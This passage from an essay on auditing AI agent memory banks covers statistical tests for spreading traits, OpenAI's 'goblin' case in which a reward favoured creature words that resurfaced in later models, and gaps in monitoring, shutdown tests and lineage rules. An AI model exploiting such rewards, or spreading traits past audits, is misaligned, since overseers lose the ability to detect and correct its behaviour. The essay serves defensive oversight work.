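where t is the number of generations between the counts. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average Y differs from zero. In the first bank, drift would produce a result this strong only about once in a hundred series. In the second, it would do so about four times in ten.

The test works poorly when a trait takes over between two counts or almost disappears. *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model* (Guerrero Montero and Blythe, 2023) offers an estimator that remains reliable then and also suits cultural data such as word counts.

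An auditor can work out in advance how long a series has to be. In a bank of N notes, drift moves the logarithm by a standard deviation of 1/√(Np(1 − p)) per generation. Over T generations this grows to √T times as much, while a steady advantage adds sT. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level, sT has to be about 2.8 times the drift, so

T ≈ 8/(s²Np(1 − p)).

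For a phrase that starts at 20% of the bank, the auditor needs roughly this many generations:

| Advantage s | 1,000 notes | 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | Over 300 | 50 |

These figures assume that the auditor counts every note and knows from the tags how strong the drift is. If a bank of 1,000 notes drifts as much as a bank of 475 would, the waiting times roughly double.

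If someone has to read a note to tell whether it has the trait, the auditor may have to use samples. Lynch and Ho show that spreading the same amount of work over more generations gives a more precise estimate of the trait's advantage. In a bank large enough for drift to be negligible, reading 50 notes in each of 40 generations gives an estimate about four times as precise as reading 200 in each of ten. Their method underestimates the advantage of very rare traits (at s = 0.05, those with no more than a few dozen copies).

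Text on the web has no clear generations, so the auditor must choose how to divide up time, and that choice can change the result. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) applied the frequency increment test to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They divided 200 years of text in 13 different ways. Most divisions showed selection on three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones, and only four verbs showed selection in most divisions. An auditor of phrases should try several divisions and treat the result as undecided if it keeps changing.

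Testing many phrases also produces false alarms. Among 1,000 phrases without any advantage, about 50 will appear to have one at the 5% significance level, so the auditor should retest the flagged phrases on later generations.

### Warning signs

When most entries descend from a few ancestors, selection may be the cause, but drift also eliminates lineages. In the earlier calculation, 84% of single copies left no descendants after ten generations of pure drift, so a bank that started with 1,000 notes should still have descendants of about 160 of them. If nearly all the entries descend from five, the auditor should find out what those five had in common.

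Redwood Research suggests watching how often agents refer to an entry. A rise is harmless if the entry helps, so the operator should check whether it improves results by withholding it from a random tenth of the jobs that would have retrieved it. If those jobs go just as well without the entry while its use keeps rising, it is spreading for some reason other than its usefulness. This test is more reliable than comparing jobs that retrieved the entry with jobs that didn't, because the entry may come up mainly in hard cases.

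Removed traits can also return. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of other responses.

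OpenAI then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the versions with creature words higher. Creature mentions also rose in nearly the same proportion when the model had no Nerdy instruction.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had that personality. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI suggests that developers' reuse of earlier outputs could explain the return, but it doesn't report training a model without those examples, so their share of the effect is unknown. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a filter for "goblin" alone would have missed.

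Broader measures of drift are less useful for catching a single trait. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes measuring how far a memory's overall meaning has moved from a trusted reference. A phrase in 5% of the notes would hardly change that distance, but a batch of correct new lessons might change it a lot. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to trace a change in an agent's behaviour to the memory that caused it, while keeping slow replays out of the live service. That method could identify a harmful note, but the operator would still need the log to find the note's relatives.

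### Why tests before release miss slow accumulation

Suppose one note in a bank of 1,000 has a harmful trait that spreads by 10% per generation. After ten generations, it will be in two or three notes on average. It will take more than 70 generations to reach half the bank. A test that runs for ten generations will probably find nothing wrong, even if the testers choose good tasks and score them correctly.

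Redwood Research adds that a developer might build an artificial memory bank as large as a real one, but couldn't give it the same long history of selection. The regular audits it favours would help, but it acknowledges that the auditors may be busy with the next model by then.

Repeated audits need a fixed standard of comparison, because an agent's tasks also change over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues designed a protocol that separates the effect of accumulated memory from the effect of changes in the stream of tasks. They applied it to eight memory designs and found that unsafe behaviour grew substantially more in some than in others. An operator can run the same test jobs on a snapshot of the memory every month, with the model unchanged.

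Ordinary use can also reveal failures unrelated to accumulation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests missed unwanted behaviour that appeared when staff used a long-running model under monitoring. The company paused access and built new tests from the behaviour it had seen.

### Rana and Singh's evolvability assessment

In their letter of July 2026, Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. An assessor would look for five properties:

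1. The system can replicate or create new instances on its own.
2. Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and can be inherited.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
4. Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion exert selection.
5. The system has access to an environment, for instance through a browser, cloud resources or robots.

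The second, third and fourth correspond roughly to Lewontin's conditions. Evolution doesn't require access to an environment, but that access affects how much harm an evolving system could do.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records for system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. Release would depend on explicit thresholds. Agents couldn't acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision. They would run in isolated environments, with independent logs of high-risk tool calls, and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Every variant would need a signature that the developer could revoke.

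For adapters, lineage records would reveal a program that keeps cloning the most heavily used ones, and revocable signatures would let a developer withdraw a bad variant along with its known descendants.

These checks fit memory banks less well. The "restate the request" note spread among customer-service agents that never created a new instance, so an assessor who applied the first property only to whole agents might pass them. The note spread because of search rankings and the agents' writing habits. Neither is on the list of selection pressures, though an assessor could count them under survival. A record of successive memory states would show the note becoming common but not which copies came from which. The required records don't include training data, so the goblins could have passed from one model's outputs to the next model's training examples without appearing in those records.

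The thresholds are mostly prohibitions and required safeguards. Rana and Singh don't limit how fast a trait may spread or how faithfully a pipeline may copy, or say how many of the five properties should trigger controls. An operator could add a limit for fragments, such as suspending the copying of any trait that has clearly outgrown its tagged controls in two separate series. The limit should be stricter for notes that affect money or safety than for notes about tone.

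### Existing rules and commitments

None of the rules and company commitments discussed here requires a lineage log for fragments. Among the laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the European Commission's *Article 12* will require such systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring matters for systems that continue to learn after release.

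An agent that rewrites its own memory seems to be the sort of system the preamble refers to, but an event log can satisfy the article without recording any note's parents. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs. These would help trace an adapter or a batch of generated text, but not an individual memory entry.

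AI companies' safety policies mostly concern what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. The policies it reviewed set thresholds for capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or replicating autonomously. A useless phrase can spread through a memory bank without bringing a model near any of these thresholds.

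The closest commitment from a laboratory is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities, and to use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. Such records could show where an adapter or a training set came from. But the goal covers only Anthropic's internal development, not the memory banks that customers build around its models.
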